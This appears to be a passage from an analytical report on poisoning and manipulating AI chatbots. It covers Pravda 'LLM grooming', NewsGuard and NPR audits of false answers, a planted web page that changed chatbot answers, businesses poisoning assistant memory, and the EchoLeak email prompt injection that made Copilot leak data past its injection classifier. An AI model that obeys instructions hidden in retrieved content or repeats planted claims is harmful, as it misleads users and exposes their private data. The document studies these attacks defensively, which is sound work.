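Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of successful "LLM grooming", the practice of seeding the web with falsehoods so that AI systems will learn or retrieve them. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite Pravda on all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. This is a reasonable test for falsehoods absorbed in training but a poor one for falsehoods found by search. In laboratory experiments, planted passages hardly ever came up for untargeted questions and did worse against many genuine documents. Successful poisoning of web search would therefore produce results much like those Alyukov and colleagues found.

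They also point out that Pravda republishes all kinds of pro-Kremlin content, whereas a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even without targeting them. Lawfare reports that some false stories reach search results because they have spread so widely, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. The two explanations are compatible, since a planted page is most likely to succeed where reliable coverage is lacking.

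The language of the question may matter as much as the topic. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached, which suggests that the difference came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages. An assistant can cite a source without endorsing it, so these figures don't show how many answers were false. But they suggest that tests in English, such as those of Alyukov and colleagues, are a poor guide to the risk for people who ask in Russian.

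The remedy depends on the cause. More reliable reporting would fill data voids, but a single correction isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about claims both before and after it had written about them. GDI suggests excluding sites known to belong to hostile states. This is weaker than the list of approved documents that worked well for building regulations, because it lets in any site that nobody has identified yet. It could also miss content that reaches a chatbot through a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda pages.

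### NewsGuard's yearly comparison

NewsGuard also runs a regular audit of false claims in the news, not only Russian propaganda. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The first two rows of the table come from that report, and the other two are derived from its figures.

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a false claim | 18% | 35% |
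| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated a false claim, among questions answered | 26% | 35% |

The share of all questions that received a false answer nearly doubled, but the chatbots also answered many more questions. The error rate among answered questions rose by about a third, from 18/69 (about 26%) to 35%. Users also received more correct answers, 65 per 100 questions instead of 51. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that a broader failure rate, which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

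Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how bad a false answer is compared with a refusal. If a refusal counts as 1 and a false answer as c, the total harm per 100 questions was 31 + 18c in 2024 and 35c in 2025, so the later chatbots are worse if c is above about 1.8. The true value is probably much higher than that for someone asking about a medicine or an election, but it may not be for someone who would otherwise have found the same falsehood through an ordinary search.

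NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions about current events but exposed them to unreliable pages. This fits the experiments in which models declined to answer less often when given documents. But the audit can't isolate the effect of search, because the models also changed over the year.

The results also swing from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a false-answer rate of 20%, so the rate rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as over the whole year. The broader failure rate fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. By January 2026, the false-answer rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The August 2025 and January 2026 audits each used only ten false claims, so a few unusually convincing claims can change the result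 a lot, and comparing two single months gives only weak evidence of a trend.

The scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 the share of answers with a false claim ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and Perplexity at 47%. With ten claims and three question styles, each chatbot would have answered 30 questions, so Claude gave only two fewer false answers than Gemini. The gap between Claude and Pi is too large to be due to chance. Rankings also change between tests. Gemini had the second-lowest rate here, but the highest of the four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested that April.

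### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Ordinary search results also contain propaganda, so a chatbot's error rate alone doesn't show whether people would be better off without it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots with search results. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. Researchers from NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

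In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and collected the first page of results. It also collected the AI summaries above the results, except on Yandex, which rarely produced them.

NPR graded each AI answer on whether it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview correctly rejected the premise of the question about the monastery.

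For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often.

This measure is lenient to both search engines and AI systems, since a results page passes if it has one good link, even if the user clicks on a bad one, and an AI answer passes if it contains a warning anywhere in it. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer said only in its sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the claim. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a careful reader could find out than of what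 a hurried reader would believe.

Google's AI summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, Bing's failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. The questions that triggered a summary may also have been easier or harder than the rest, which could distort the comparison with search results.

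AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them. Most chatbots could therefore find propaganda and still reject it. The short factual questions used in the laboratory rarely gave models a chance to do this. But sources seemed to matter for Claude, whose failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones. This is only a correlation. These sites may have misled Claude, or the harder narratives may have had fewer good sources.

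Google objected to the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and not representative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google is right that the questions weren't representative, so the test can't estimate how often its users see false summaries. This matters less for the comparison between chatbots and search engines, because NPR asked both the same questions. Google's point about context is harder to assess without reading the answers, but NPR meant its category of muddled answers to capture partly useful ones.

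Google also said it had already updated some of the responses, and Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft. These changes help people who type those questions, but they don't show that the products would do better on new narratives. Repeating the test with the same questions would therefore make the products look more reliable than they are.

NewsGuard published another audit the same month, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026). It reports that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time, which is close to NPR's result. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Their failure rate therefore overstates how often they repeated propaganda, although a refusal also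 leaves the user without a correction.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in all these results, since it sells data that AI companies can use to guard against false claims. This interest is a good reason to publish its questions and grades in full. The interest is less of a worry in the NPR test, because NPR reviewed the answers itself and the result was fairly favourable to chatbots.

### Planted pages and biased recommendations

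Commercial manipulation aims to sell products and doesn't require state backing. In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating this as fact, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Google and OpenAI said they knew about the problem and were working on it.

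The experiment shows that one page can be enough to change an AI's answer, at least on a subject that nobody else has written about. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival page naming herself the champion, the AI still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article explained that it was untrue. This fits the laboratory results, although two attempts can't establish a success rate.

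The page was unlikely to harm anyone who believed it. But Germain also found companies influencing answers about health and personal finance. In one case, answers about a medical product drew on a fake study. He gave Scientific American no examples of people who had lost money or fallen ill as a result. He also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44% of its answers cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Such a ranking may be accurate, so this figure measures how often answers rely on advertising, not how often they are wrong.

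Microsoft (2026) reported in February on a different kind of attempt, which targets the notes that many assistants keep about their users between conversations, such as the user's preferences. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 distinct attempts to make assistants remember a particular company as a trusted or preferred source. The attempts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products and others in fields such as health, finance and law.

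Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and continues to update them, and it advises users to check what their assistants have stored and delete anything suspicious. Its examples of harm, such as a company signing a large contract on biased advice, are hypothetical.

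Such attempts would also be hard to detect in the audits described so far, because an auditor who starts from a fresh account sees an assistant with no memories, while a customer's assistant might favour one company for months. The 50 attempts come only from email traffic that Microsoft examined, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for assistants in general.

### EchoLeak

In the cases so far, manipulated text could bias or falsify an answer. In January 2025, Aim Security found that it could also expose private data. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a worker's emails, files and chats, and Aim showed that hidden instructions in an incoming email could make it send some of that information to an attacker. The worker didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents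 being hacked*, calls it the first known attack of this kind on an AI agent.

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection that defeated both kinds of safeguard at once. Retrieval brought the attacker's email into the text that Copilot worked from. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and other protections against data leaving the system. It isn't known how often the classifier would have caught similar attacks.

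Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The company told Goldman that no customers were affected. The public evidence shows a serious weakness but no theft, although only Microsoft has said that nobody exploited it.

The repair took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman was very long for such a flaw. He said this was partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle it. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Gruss argues that agents are vulnerable because they process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, so lasting protection would need either a new design that separates the two or mandatory controls around each agent. Aim benefits from this diagnosis because it sells protection for AI agents, but the proofs about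 filters also support controls on what an agent can do.
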